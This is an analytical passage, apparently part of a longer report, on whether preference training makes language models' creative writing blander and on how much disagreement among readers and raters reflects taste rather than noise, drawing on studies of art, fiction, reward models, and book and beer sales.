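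The gain in ideas was less clear. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the team could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. Some of the added variety may therefore be in the wording, and the team didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

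Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used a prompt that asks the model for several responses and the probability of each. On poems, stories and jokes, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response at a time. They report that it recovered 66.8% of the diversity of the base model, the version before any training on instructions or preferences. Human ratings improved by 25.7%.

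The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many possible answers, and the method did about as well as a plain request for many answers, and sometimes worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and the version with probabilities covered 87.2%. Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list, since having one coffee joke already in the list may make the model more likely to write a different one next.

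### The same models before and after preference training

Similarity among finished models doesn't reveal which stage of training produced it. For that, researchers need to compare the same model at different stages.

Evidence from creative writing suggests that preference training greatly reduces variety. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar summarize a 2024 study by Behnam Mohammadi, which found that versions of Meta's Llama 2 with preference training had three to six times less entropy when they told stories and generated ideas. Entropy here measures how unpredictable each next piece of text is. The outputs also clustered around a few themes. Results on other tasks are less consistent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews another 2024 study, which found that preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful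 difference when models followed general instructions.

Models also lose diversity at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows models that share a base through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. A version that writes out its reasoning lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while a version meant for ordinary instructions lost it during DPO.

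Averaging readers' preferences can't easily explain a loss of diversity during fine-tuning, because nobody has compared two outputs by then. But the results from another version of the model in the same study are consistent with preferences playing a role. That version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no reward for creative writing, and it kept about 100% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. It won only about half of its comparisons, though, so the writing didn't improve.

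Imitation doesn't have to narrow a model, either. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers matched, both for models and for the people they were imitating. On three social surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models initially gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough fine-tuning on real answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and both kinds moved toward the human level.

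They also proved that the gap in matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A model that imitates a varied population accurately enough must therefore be about as varied as that population. This guarantee doesn't extend to preference training, because its optimum is a distribution tilted toward high scores rather than the distribution of what people write.

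### Other causes of bland writing

A reader who finds a model's stories bland might blame the averaging of tastes, but several other mechanisms would produce the same impression.

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to choose familiar text. Their evidence comes from 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues measured predictability as the average log probability that a base model assigned to the text. The estimated weight on predictability was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

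To see how this changes training, suppose that the reward is the text's true value plus α times its log probability under the reference model. Put that into the KL formula and the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a conventional story that was three times as likely as a strange one of equal value becomes nine times as likely. The estimate of 0.57 can't be put directly into this formula because it comes from averages per token (a small piece of text), while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. Typicality bias can also add to the effect of divided tastes. If readers would otherwise split evenly between two stories, a slight liking for the familiar gives the conventional one a lead, and training amplifies it.

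Correctness is only one kind of quality, though, and raters may have preferred predictable answers because they were clearer or better organized. The dataset also consists of chatbot answers, not fiction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text drops at both extremes of probability and that very improbable text is often defective. Some of the apparent bias toward the familiar may therefore be a reasonable dislike of defective text.

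AI judges could add a shared taste. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had 28 configurations of vision models rank K-pop videos without the sound. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 means no agreement, 1 means identical rankings), ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 across 14 groups of performers. Six configurations of audio models that ranked the songs agreed much less, from 0.14 to 0.43. Many of the vision models were different sizes of the same product, so the 28 configurations amount to far fewer than 28 independent judges. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with several such judges might get less disagreement than the number of judges suggests. Discarding the pairs that split the judges, as the *Rewarding Creativity* team did, removes the disagreement that remains.

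*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that training after the base stage made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge. This is little sign that blander models become judges with blander tastes, which is one step in a possible loop where those judges then train still blander models.

Shared training data could make different companies' models alike before any rater is involved. Jiang and colleagues suggest common data sources and text from other models as possible reasons for the resemblance. Safety tuning, which teaches models to avoid harmful content, could also make fiction tamer by discouraging cruelty, sex or moral ambiguity. But it is a poor explanation for the river metaphor, since a metaphor about a thief or a glacier would be no more harmful. The format of a conversation may also matter, as *The Price of Format*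 (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that current prompting conventions may suppress diversity.

These causes can operate at the same time, but they predict different experimental results:

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Averaging over readers | A model trained on one reader's choices writes less bland stories than one trained on the same number of pooled choices |
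| Liking for the familiar | Even a model trained on one reader's choices drifts toward predictable text |
| Shared training data | Base models from different companies already resemble one another |
| Safety tuning | Dark or risky subjects lose much more variety than harmless ones |
| Similar AI judges | Variety returns when human labels replace AI labels |
| Conversation format | The same model becomes more varied without the usual chat formatting |

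Comparing a model trained on one reader's preferences with one trained on pooled preferences would be the most direct test of averaging. Personal reward models like those in *LiteraryTaste* would be a good starting point. Both models would need the same base, the same number of labels and the same β, because a difference in any of these could change the output even if readers' tastes didn't differ.

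### Less varied or less divisive?

The similarity and entropy figures measure how varied a model's texts are, not how much readers disagree about each one. A model that wrote the same divisive story fifty times would look collapsed on these measures, but the story would still be polarizing.

None of the before-and-after comparisons above settles whether preference training makes stories less divisive. Jiang and colleagues come closest to having the right data, because they had 25 people judge each response or pair of responses. The annotators often split over which of two responses was better, so readers can disagree about the output of models that repeat themselves. But those votes don't show whether preference training increased or reduced that disagreement. Some split votes may also reflect indifference.

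A direct test would have the same readers rate stories that one model wrote before and after preference training, using a numerical scale and without knowing which version wrote each story. The ratings could become more or less spread out. Some stories that a minority loves should become rarer with pooled training, but it can favor stories like C that a majority likes and a minority hates. It also removes incoherent stories that nearly everyone dislikes, which could increase the average spread of ratings. Researchers would need to compare stories with similar mean ratings and look for clusters of ratings at both ends of the scale. They would also need some readers to rate the same story twice, to separate taste from rating noise.

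## How much disagreement about creative work is taste and how much is noise?

If one reader gives a story a 9 and another gives it a 3, the gap may come from taste or from rating noise. Averaging many ratings harmlessly removes the noise, but it also removes the differences in taste that show which readers would love the story.

### Splitting a set of ratings

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate a ghost story and a heist story, then rate both again a week later:

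| Reader and story | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, ghost story | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Ana, heist story | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben, ghost story | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben, heist story | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The eight ratings average 5, and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is 6. It splits into three parts:

- Shared appeal contributes 1. The ghost story averages 6 and the heist story 4, so each is 1 point from the overall mean.
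- Taste contributes 4. With identical tastes, Ana and Ben would both average 6 for the ghost story and 4 for the heist story. Each of their actual averages is 2 points away from that, and 2 squared is 4.
- Noise contributes 1, because each rating is 1 point from that reader's own average for the story.

So taste makes up 67% of the variance, and shared appeal and noise make up 17% each. The first ratings alone could not have shown this. Ana gave the ghost story a 7 and Ben gave it a 5, but two people with the same opinion could easily differ by that much if they answered a little carelessly. Only the second round, when Ana gave it a 9 and Ben gave it a 3, suggests that they really disagree.

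Real studies use many more people and works, and a statistical model that corrects for the noise left in an average of two ratings. They also estimate a fourth part, each rater's general leniency, which is zero in the example because Ana and Ben both average 5.

Two correlations give a quick version of the same split. Write S for the variance due to shared appeal, T for taste and N for noise. Across many works,

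correlation between one person's first and second ratings = (S + T) / (S + T + N)

correlation between two people's ratings = S / (S + T + N)

The share of the variation due to individual differences, such as taste, is people's correlation with their own earlier ratings minus their correlation with other people's. The share due to noise is 1 minus the first correlation. Leniency doesn't affect either correlation, because adding a point to all of someone's ratings doesn't change how they correlate with others. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people judging the gender of unfamiliar faces had a correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier answers and 0.79 with other people's, so 8% of the variation was due to individual differences and 13% to noise. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which gives 25% and 38%.

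Having people rate the same works again doesn't separate taste from noise perfectly. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If someone really changes their mind between ratings, the change is wrongly counted as noise.

### Taste in paintings and voices

Psychologists have measured this split for pictures using a method that Johannes Hönekopp introduced in 2006 to study attractive faces. Hönekopp found that shared and private taste mattered about equally. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to art. They had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and do it again a week later. About half followed their own taste, with these results:

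| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared appeal | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Changes between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Shared appeal makes some paintings more popular than others, but it can't make two people disagree about the same painting. With shared appeal excluded, taste accounts for about 56% of the disagreement over a painting, noise for 27% and leniency for 16%. Leniency is hard to classify because a woman who gave every painting a low rating may dislike abstract art, or she may just avoid the top of the scale.

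Leder and colleagues' best-known figure, that private taste makes up about 75% of taste in abstract art, is based on Hönekopp's "beholder index", T / (T + S), which leaves out noise. The index can therefore be high even when ratings are very noisy. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024), it ranged from 0.59 for speech directed at infants to 0.75 for speech directed at adults, but listeners' first and second ratings had an average correlation of only 0.49. If that average held for every style, taste would explain only 36% to 42% of the disagreement between listeners, ignoring differences in leniency. The same calculation gives 67% for the paintings.

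The index also depends on which works the researchers choose. Leder and colleagues mixed paintings that earlier viewers had liked and disliked, because Hönekopp had warned that a uniform set can exaggerate private taste. If the variance in shared appeal had been half as large, the index would have risen from 0.74 to 0.85, even though nobody's taste had changed. Most measures of agreement have this problem, because people agree less about works that are similarly good, even if their tastes are no further apart.

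*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024) summarizes earlier findings that people agree strongly about faces and landscapes but much less about abstract images. People may share preferences when they share associations, an explanation that *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* attributes to Edward Vessel and Nava Rubin. Most people see similar things in a photograph of a beach, while an abstract image means something different to each viewer. By that reasoning, experimental fiction should divide readers by taste more than a conventional thriller does, but these studies didn't test stories.

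Training in art may not make people agree more about artworks. *Warm, lively, rough?* compared art history students with psychology students, who knew much less about art. The art history students agreed with each other no more than the psychology students did on descriptions, such as whether a work seemed warm or lively. Experts could still agree more about quality, though.

Asking people to set their own taste aside also does little to produce a consensus. Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to rate the pictures as people in general would. For paintings, taste fell from 46.5% to 38.2% of the variance, but shared appeal rose only from 15.9% to 17.9%, while noise rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. A company that asks its raters to imagine the average reader might therefore get labels that are less personal but also less reliable.

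None of this stops the average from being dependable. Any two women's ratings of the paintings had a correlation of only about 0.2, yet the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92 (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1). The reliability of an average over n people is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the typical correlation between two of them. With r at 0.2, one person's rating has a reliability of 0.2, but the average of 46 people's ratings reaches 0.92. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar pattern for a standard set of images, with a reliability of 0.976 for the average beauty ratings and a typical correlation of 0.40 between two people. A developer can therefore collect very stable labels from people who like quite different things. The stability shows that another crowd would produce a similar average, but the average may still be a poor guide to what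 any one person likes.

### Professionals judging AI designs

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement among 28 creative professionals who judged AI output in five domains: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. For each prompt, professionals in that field compared every pair of outputs from four models, then rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. The prompts covered three phases of a project: first ideas, a mockup and final refinements.

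The professionals agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. Their comments suggest this was because nearly everyone objected to illegible text or a broken layout, but people chose between competent designs based on what they liked. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish" while another thought it looked cheap, and the image's scores for visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. In the refinement phase, outputs with the top score for usability finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the lowest score.

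Professionals' agreement on rankings, measured by Kendall's W, rose from 0.345 to 0.549 for advertising images but fell from 0.484 to 0.333 for landing pages. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the rise to comments increasingly concerning checkable matters such as typography, which grew from 3% of mentions to about 34%. By the last phase, all the landing pages worked, which they say left more room for personal preference.

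These panels had only about five people per domain. Five people who rank designs at random will still produce a W of 0.20 on average, so the landing page figures are closer to chance than they look. The table converts W into the average correlation between two raters, (5W − 1) / 4, assuming panels of five. The last column gives the gap in average visual appeal rating between the highest-rated and lowest-rated models.

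| Domain and phase | Kendall's W | Correlation between two raters | Gap in visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images, ideas | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Advertising images, mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Advertising images, refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Landing pages, ideas | 0.484 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.293 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Landing pages, refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

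In both domains, agreement was higher when the models' averages were further apart. The professionals may have disagreed more about landing pages in the later phases because the pages had become equally good, even if taste played no larger part than before. But diverging tastes also pull the averages together, so the closer averages could be a result of the disagreement.

Hopkins and colleagues write that professional disagreement reflects "genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". The professionals' comments make this plausible for some of the disagreement, but people can also give good reasons for a choice they wouldn't repeat. Each professional judged each pair only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement would persist if they judged the pairs again. Someone who prefers the first design to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first has been inconsistent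 at least once, so counting such circles in the existing choices would give a rough idea of how often professionals are inconsistent.

Other agreement figures from the same study are a reason for caution. Hopkins and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each model in each domain and phase. Alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Of the 60 values, 12 were below zero and only 17 were above 0.25. With so few raters, individual values can easily be much too high or too low.

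### Readers of stories

Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, asked what an average rating hides about a story. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 12 stories of about 400 words on three topics in four tones. The surreal version of a story about an AI shutting itself down describes the experience as a series of tastes, while the clinical version reads like a technical report. Each of 115 readers rated one story's creativity on a seven-point scale, and each story had 8 to 11 readers.

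Readers disagreed less about stories with higher average ratings (the correlation between a story's average rating and the standard deviation of its ratings was −0.71). They nearly agreed about stories that averaged above 5.5, but disagreed much more about those in the middle. Sathya and colleagues conclude that an average of around 4.5 often reflects polarization rather than mediocrity.

The data don't fully support the conclusion. They show that readers often disagree about stories with middling averages, but a large SD isn't evidence that readers split into fans and detractors. With 12 stories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.23, and part of it probably arises because ratings that average near the top of the scale can't vary much. Each reader saw only one story, so a low rating might reflect dislike of that story, a habit of rating harshly or inattention.

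The readers rated creativity twice, but the differences between their two ratings may not be only noise. The second question came after eleven others about plot, style, emotion and so on, and asked whether they *still* considered the story creative after reflection. Ratings rose by 0.30 on average for the clinical stories and fell by 0.21 for the melancholic ones. Random noise would mostly cancel out in such averages, so readers may have changed their minds.

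The study also suggests that some disagreement comes from how raters interpret the question, rather than from taste or carelessness. Empathy with the characters was the strongest predictor of how much people enjoyed a story, with 21% of the total weight, but it had less than 1% of the weight for creativity. If a company asks raters which story is "better", one may answer about enjoyment and another about originality, so they could disagree even if they had the same reaction to both stories. The company could remove that disagreement by asking a clearer question, but not by adding more raters.

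The *LiteraryTaste* experiment gives indirect evidence that readers of fiction have stable tastes. Its 60 readers barely agreed with one another, but models trained on one reader's choices predicted that person's other choices 75.8% of the time. Noise limits how well any model can do this. If a reader picks their usual favorite of two excerpts with probability c, no model can predict the choice correctly more often than c. The reader would make the same choice twice with probability

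c² + (1 − c)²

At c = 0.758, readers would agree with themselves 63% of the time. Two different readers agreed about 57% of the time, judging by the reported kappa of 0.14 and assuming 50% agreement by chance. Readers would therefore agree with themselves at least somewhat more often than with other people, as stable taste predicts.

This argument depends heavily on the accuracy figure, which is probably somewhat inflated. If the real accuracy were 68%, the calculation would show only that self-agreement is at least 56%, and the evidence for taste would disappear. Self-agreement could still be much higher, because a model trained on fewer than a hundred choices is unlikely to capture everything a reader likes.

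Asking some of the readers to choose again would separate taste from noise more directly, and it wouldn't cost much. With 200 repeated story ratings, a company could estimate the noise variance to within about 20%, assuming the noise is roughly bell-shaped. Readers should give the second rating days or weeks later, without seeing their first.

### Reward models and contested answers

*Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 study of chatbot data, sorted the causes of disagreement into four broad classes: unclear requests, the style of the answer, refusals to answer, and annotation errors. Only annotation errors are plainly noise. The study also found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models failed to distinguish preferences that everyone shared from those held by only a majority. This is expected when a dataset keeps only the majority's choice for each pair.

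Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models as part of their study of repetition. They chose 50 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of real users' requests, and 15 varied answers to each. Each answer received ratings from 25 people on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. Across all 750 answers, the average correlation was only 0.33.

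The correlation was usually lower for answers that divided people. Jiang and colleagues mostly measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when raters use all five scores equally often. The correlation was 0.29 among the 120 answers with the highest entropy, 0.18 among the top 60, and −0.07 among the top 30. They had expected this, because reward models learn mostly from examples that people agree about.

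But selecting answers by the entropy of their ratings also narrows the range of average ratings. If raters use all five scores equally often, the entropy is 2.32 bits and the average has to be 3. An answer that averages 4.5 can't have more than about 1.37 bits. The most contested answers therefore tend to have middling averages, and answers with nearly equal averages are harder for any judge to rank correctly.

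The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let u be the spread of average ratings in the smaller set as a fraction of the spread in the full set. If the relationship is linear and its scatter stays the same, a correlation of r becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Halving the spread would lower r from 0.33 to 0.17. That would explain the whole drop among the 60 most contested answers, even if the reward models judged them as well as the rest.

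Jiang and colleagues' other results allow a rough test of this explanation, because they also selected answers with similar average ratings, regardless of how much people disagreed about each one:

| How the answers were chosen | Number of answers | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 750 | 0.33 |
| Closest average ratings | 300 | 0.10 |
| Highest entropy | 60 | 0.18 |
| Most raters outside the commonest score | 60 | 0.32 |

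Narrowing the range reduced the correlation to 0.10 even without selecting for disagreement. The correlation hardly fell when disagreement was measured as the share of raters who didn't give the most common score, which is a reasonable measure. That measure counts an answer as contested if its ratings are split evenly among 3, 4 and 5, so it may keep more answers with high averages.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 60 answers, a correlation of 0.18 has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so the original 0.33 is within range. The human averages are also less precise for contested answers. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly over the five scores, the average has a standard error of 0.28 points, which could easily change the order of answers with similar averages.

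The narrower range probably explains much of the drop, perhaps all of it. A fairer test would match each contested answer with one that had the same average rating but little disagreement, then compare how well reward models ranked the answers in each group. If the models still did worse on the contested answers, disagreement itself would be the more likely cause.

Even that test wouldn't show whether the raters disagreed because their tastes differ. The 31,250 ratings and comparisons in Infinity-Chat came from 2,296 people, or about 14 each, which is too few to learn much about what any one person likes. Having 25 people rate an answer once gives a good picture of how widely opinions vary, but some of them would have to rate it again to show how many of those opinions are stable.

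## Does a wide spread of ratings signal distinctive quality?

If people disagree mainly because of taste, the spread of a story's ratings might indicate whether it has some devoted readers despite a middling average. Monic Sun (2012), in *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?*, built an economic model in which the spread does indicate this, then tested the model's predictions on book sales.

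### From the spread to the best-matched reader

Each reader in the model has a taste distance x from the work, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst match. The reader's enjoyment, and therefore their rating, is

rating = v − t × x

Here v is quality, the work's value to a perfectly matched reader, and t is the mismatch cost, the amount of enjoyment lost as the match gets worse. Exquisite prose raises v for everyone. Violent or salacious content, which some people love and others hate, raises t.

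Suppose that everyone rates the work and that readers' distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average distance is 1/2 and its standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.29. Ratings then run evenly from v − t up to v, with

mean = v − t/2

SD = t/√12

The second equation gives t = √12 × SD. Half of √12 is √3, so putting this into the first equation gives

v = mean + √3 × SD

Suppose two stories both have an average rating of 6, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. The best-matched reader gives the first story 6.9 and the worst-matched reader gives it 5.1. For the second story, those ratings are 9.5 and 2.5. When the mean is fixed, a wider spread means the best-matched reader values the story more and the worst-matched reader values it less by the same amount.

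In Sun's own version, the raters are people who bought the product because they expected to like it. If only the best-matched share D of readers buy, the mean is v − tD/2 and the SD is tD/√12. The formula for v still holds, because the perfectly matched reader is among the buyers, but t is now √12 × SD / D. Suppose v is 9 and t is 8. Ratings from all readers would average 5 with an SD of 2.3, while ratings from the best-matched half would average 7 with an SD of 1.2. Someone who took those buyers for a cross-section of readers would expect the worst-matched reader to rate the book 5, but that reader would actually rate it 1. Paid raters, who don't choose what they read, should therefore disagree more about a niche story than its buyers do.

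### Where the formula breaks down

The √3 in the formula depends on ratings being spread evenly, as they were for the "scattered" story at the start. For the polarizing story in the same table, the formula predicts that the best-matched reader would give a rating of 12.3 out of 10. One of Sun's examples is *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the Twilight series. In May 2010, 48% of its 5,132 Amazon ratings were five stars and 21% were one star. The mean rating was 3.6 and the SD was 1.6, so the formula gives 6.4 stars out of five.

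A more serious problem is that the mean and SD don't show which side the enthusiasts are on:

| Ratings | Mean | SD | Formula's value for v | Highest actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from 20%, 5 from 80% | 6 | 2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 7 from 80%, 2 from 20% | 6 | 2 | 9.5 | 7 |

A few readers adore the first story. Nobody adores the second, which most people find decent and a few dislike. When ratings fall into two groups, with a share f of readers in the upper one, that group's rating is

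mean + SD × √((1 − f)/f)

This is two SDs above the mean when f is 20%, but only half an SD above when f is 80%. Sun notes that the mean and variance fully describe the ratings only because the model assumes a uniform distribution, and leaves skewed ratings to later research. A developer who has the individual ratings can look at the top ones directly.

The formula also treats all disagreement as taste. In Leder and colleagues' study of abstract paintings, taste accounted for about 56% of the variance in ratings of the same painting. The SD due to taste would then be about 75% of the total SD, so the formula would overstate the gap between the mean rating and the best-matched viewer's rating by about a third.

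Generous and harsh raters widen the spread too. *Are some books better than others?* (2025) found that differences between readers explained 30.3% of the variance in Goodreads ratings, while differences between books explained only 3.5%. On those figures, about 31% of the variance around a typical book's average comes from some readers generally giving higher ratings than others. Subtracting each reader's own average would remove this part, but it would also remove some real differences in enjoyment, because readers who choose books well for themselves also have high averages.

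### Do divisive books sell better?

Sun's model predicts that spread helps sales only when the average rating is low. Suppose a book is worth its price only to readers who would rate it 6 or higher. If ratings average 5, nobody buys it when the standard deviation is 0.5, but 31% of readers do when it is 1.5, because the wider spread puts some of them above the threshold. If ratings average 7, everyone buys it at the smaller standard deviation but only 69% do at the larger one, because some readers now fall below 6.

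To test this, Sun followed 667 books, drawn from a list of bestsellers, on Amazon and Barnes & Noble's site from January to May 2009. Sun compared how each book's sales rank changed on the two sites, which cancels out the author's reputation, newspaper reviews and anything else that affected both sites equally.

A higher SD of Amazon ratings improved a book's relative sales there only if the book averaged below about 4.1 stars, as 35% of the books did. Judging by the estimated coefficients, raising the SD by half a star would improve the relative sales rank of a book averaging 3.5 stars by about 17% and worsen that of a book averaging 4.5 stars by about 14%. When Sun left out the interaction between the average and the SD, the SD had no significant effect. Ratings on Barnes & Noble's site had no significant effect either, perhaps because they barely changed in those months.

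The average book's rating on Amazon rose from 3.6 to 4.2 stars while its number of reviews fell, and Sun suspects that Amazon was deleting reviews, mostly negative ones. Much of the change in spread may therefore reflect deletions rather than new readers' opinions.

Attitudes to risk could also explain the result. Sun cites a 1998 experiment by Patricia West and Susan Broniarczyk in which disagreement among critics made people more likely to buy, but only when the average rating fell short of what they had hoped for. West and Broniarczyk's explanation was that someone facing a likely disappointment may prefer a gamble. Sales figures can't show whether Amazon's customers inferred that a divisive book would suit them or just took a chance on it. They also don't show whether buyers were glad they bought it.

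### Craft beer and its keenest drinkers

*When Online Reviews Meet Hyperdifferentiation* (Clemons, Gao and Hitt, 2006) provides more direct evidence about enthusiasts. Its argument starts with drinkers whose tastes lie at two extremes. A beer made for one extreme gets a 5 from half of them and a 0 from the other half, while a compromise beer gets a 2.5 from everyone. All the beers average 2.5, but nobody buys the compromise if beers for both extremes are available.

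They combined ratings from Ratebeer.com, a review site that uses a five-point scale, with annual sales for 224 American craft brewers. Sales grew by about 10% a year on average. The table shows how many percentage points faster sales grew for brewers one standard deviation higher on a given measure. The first two rows come from one statistical model and the last two from another.

| Measure of a brewer's ratings | Difference in annual growth |
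|---|---|
| Mean | +3.4 |
| Standard deviation | +3.0 |
| Mean of the top quarter | +5.1 |
| Mean of the bottom quarter | −1.9 (not significant) |

Spread predicted growth almost as well as the mean did, and the level of the top quarter of ratings had the largest coefficient. Clemons and colleagues conclude that spread helps because it comes with more very high ratings. If so, the standard deviation is a rough proxy for the highest ratings, and it is better to measure those directly.

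Each model explained only about 6% of the variation in growth, and the researchers do not claim that reviews caused sales. The sales figures also cover whole breweries, not individual beers. A brewery with one excellent beer and one poor one could have widely spread ratings even if every drinker agreed about both, so the study may mix disagreement among drinkers with differences between beers.

Enthusiasts probably matter more to a beer's sales than to a novel's. Clemons and colleagues point out that someone who loves a beer may drink close to a hundred bottles of it in a year, and that craft beer sells at a premium that a merely satisfied customer won't pay. Most people buy a novel once, at about the same price as any other. Devoted readers might make up for this by buying the author's next book, but that purchase wouldn't appear in the first book's sales.

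### Films and other mixed results

Evidence from films is much weaker. Sun cites a 2006 dissertation by Xiaoquan Zhang that found the variance of reviews played no significant role in box-office revenue. *Why Is the Crowd Divided?* (He and Bond, 2015) lists a 2010 study by Pradeep Chintagunta and colleagues that also found no effect on revenue. Another study linked dispersion to lower satisfaction with films, but in an experiment people tended to choose the film with more varied ratings. A wider spread was associated with higher sales of bath and beauty products but lower sales of video games. For hotels, *Decomposing the Variance of Consumer Ratings* (Zimmermann, Herrmann and colleagues, 2018) cites one positive result, one negative and one null.

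A study that tests only for an overall effect could miss the pattern Sun found, because gains for low-rated films and losses for high-rated ones would cancel out. Still, film is a standard example of an art whose works can attract devoted minorities, so a strong general link between spread and revenue should have shown up there.

### When do people blame taste?

He and Bond proposed that the effect of a wide spread of ratings depends on what people think caused the disagreement. People who blame the product see a risk of getting a bad one, but they worry less if they put the spread down to differences between reviewers.

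In the first experiment, 113 students chose between products using charts of 40 ratings on a ten-star scale. When both products averaged seven stars, 35% chose the one with more divided ratings if the products were desk lamps or flash drives, compared with 52.5% if they were paintings or music albums. When the product with more divided ratings averaged a full star lower, 7% chose it if it was a lamp or flash drive, and 34% if it was a painting or album.

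In a second experiment, people judged whether the ratings had more to do with the product or the reviewers, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant the reviewers were more responsible. A wide spread of ratings raised the average answer from 3.7 to 4.0 for lamps and from 3.8 to 4.7 for paintings. It also made people less willing to buy a lamp, but had no clear effect on their willingness to buy a painting.

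Paintings and lamps differ in many ways, so He and Bond next kept the product the same and varied what people knew about the reviewers. Some participants learned that the people rating an ice cream sundae had very different preferences. A wide spread of ratings did not reduce these participants' interest in the sundae. It somewhat put off participants who weren't told this, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a final experiment with a digital camera, being told that tastes differed had no overall effect. Only people who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for novelty, rated the camera higher when opinions were divided, giving it 6.3 out of 7 instead of 5.0.

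In most of these experiments, people who attributed disagreement to taste tolerated it but did not seek it out. This explanation fits the results for craft beer and lamps, but it doesn't account for the null results for films, where people surely expect tastes to differ. The experiments also test how people interpret a spread of ratings, and those interpretations may be wrong.

### Spread from uneven quality

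People sometimes disagree because they received different things. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of headphones, which some buyers dislike because of the heavy bass and others because the cord broke. Their model includes a failure rate alongside Sun's quality and mismatch cost, and gives every broken item a rating of zero.

A few ratings of zero add a lot of variance because they lie so far from the mean. In one example, a product with an average rating of 4 fails 2.3% of the time, and those failures account for about 36% of the variance. The source of the variance matters more than the total. In another example, two products both average 4, and one has 50% more variance but sells at a 13% higher price to more than three times as many buyers, because more of its variance comes from differences in taste.

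Zimmermann and colleagues also dispute Sun's prediction about demand. Sellers who can set their own price respond to taste variance by charging fans more, which drives other buyers away. Demand then rises with variance only if the average buyer's enjoyment is below zero, which Zimmermann and colleagues consider unrealistic. In Sun's model with a fixed price, however, the average only has to be below the price, as in the example with a threshold of 6. Sun's book test controlled for price, so this objection doesn't undermine it.

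They classify books and films as goods that don't normally fail, since everyone gets the same one. That is true of a finished story but not of a story generator, which may give two readers different stories for the same prompt. Suppose half its stories get a 9 from everyone and half get a 3 from everyone. The pooled ratings have a mean of 6 and an SD of 3. To separate this kind of spread from disagreement between readers, a developer needs several people to rate each story:

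total variance = average variance within a story + variance of the stories' averages

Only the variance within a story can reflect taste. In this case it is zero, and all the spread comes from the generator.

### The ends of the scale

A rating scale limits how far opinions can spread. A story can average 9.5 out of 10 only if nearly everyone rates it highly, while a story that averages 5.5 could have any pattern from complete agreement to an even split between 1s and 10s. Mestdagh (2017), in *Sidelining the mean*, shows that for a given mean, variance is greatest when every rating is at one end of the scale or the other, apart from at most one. With many ratings on a scale from a to b, the largest possible SD is

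√((mean − a) × (b − mean))

On a scale from 1 to 10, that gives:

| Mean | Largest possible SD |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 3.7 |
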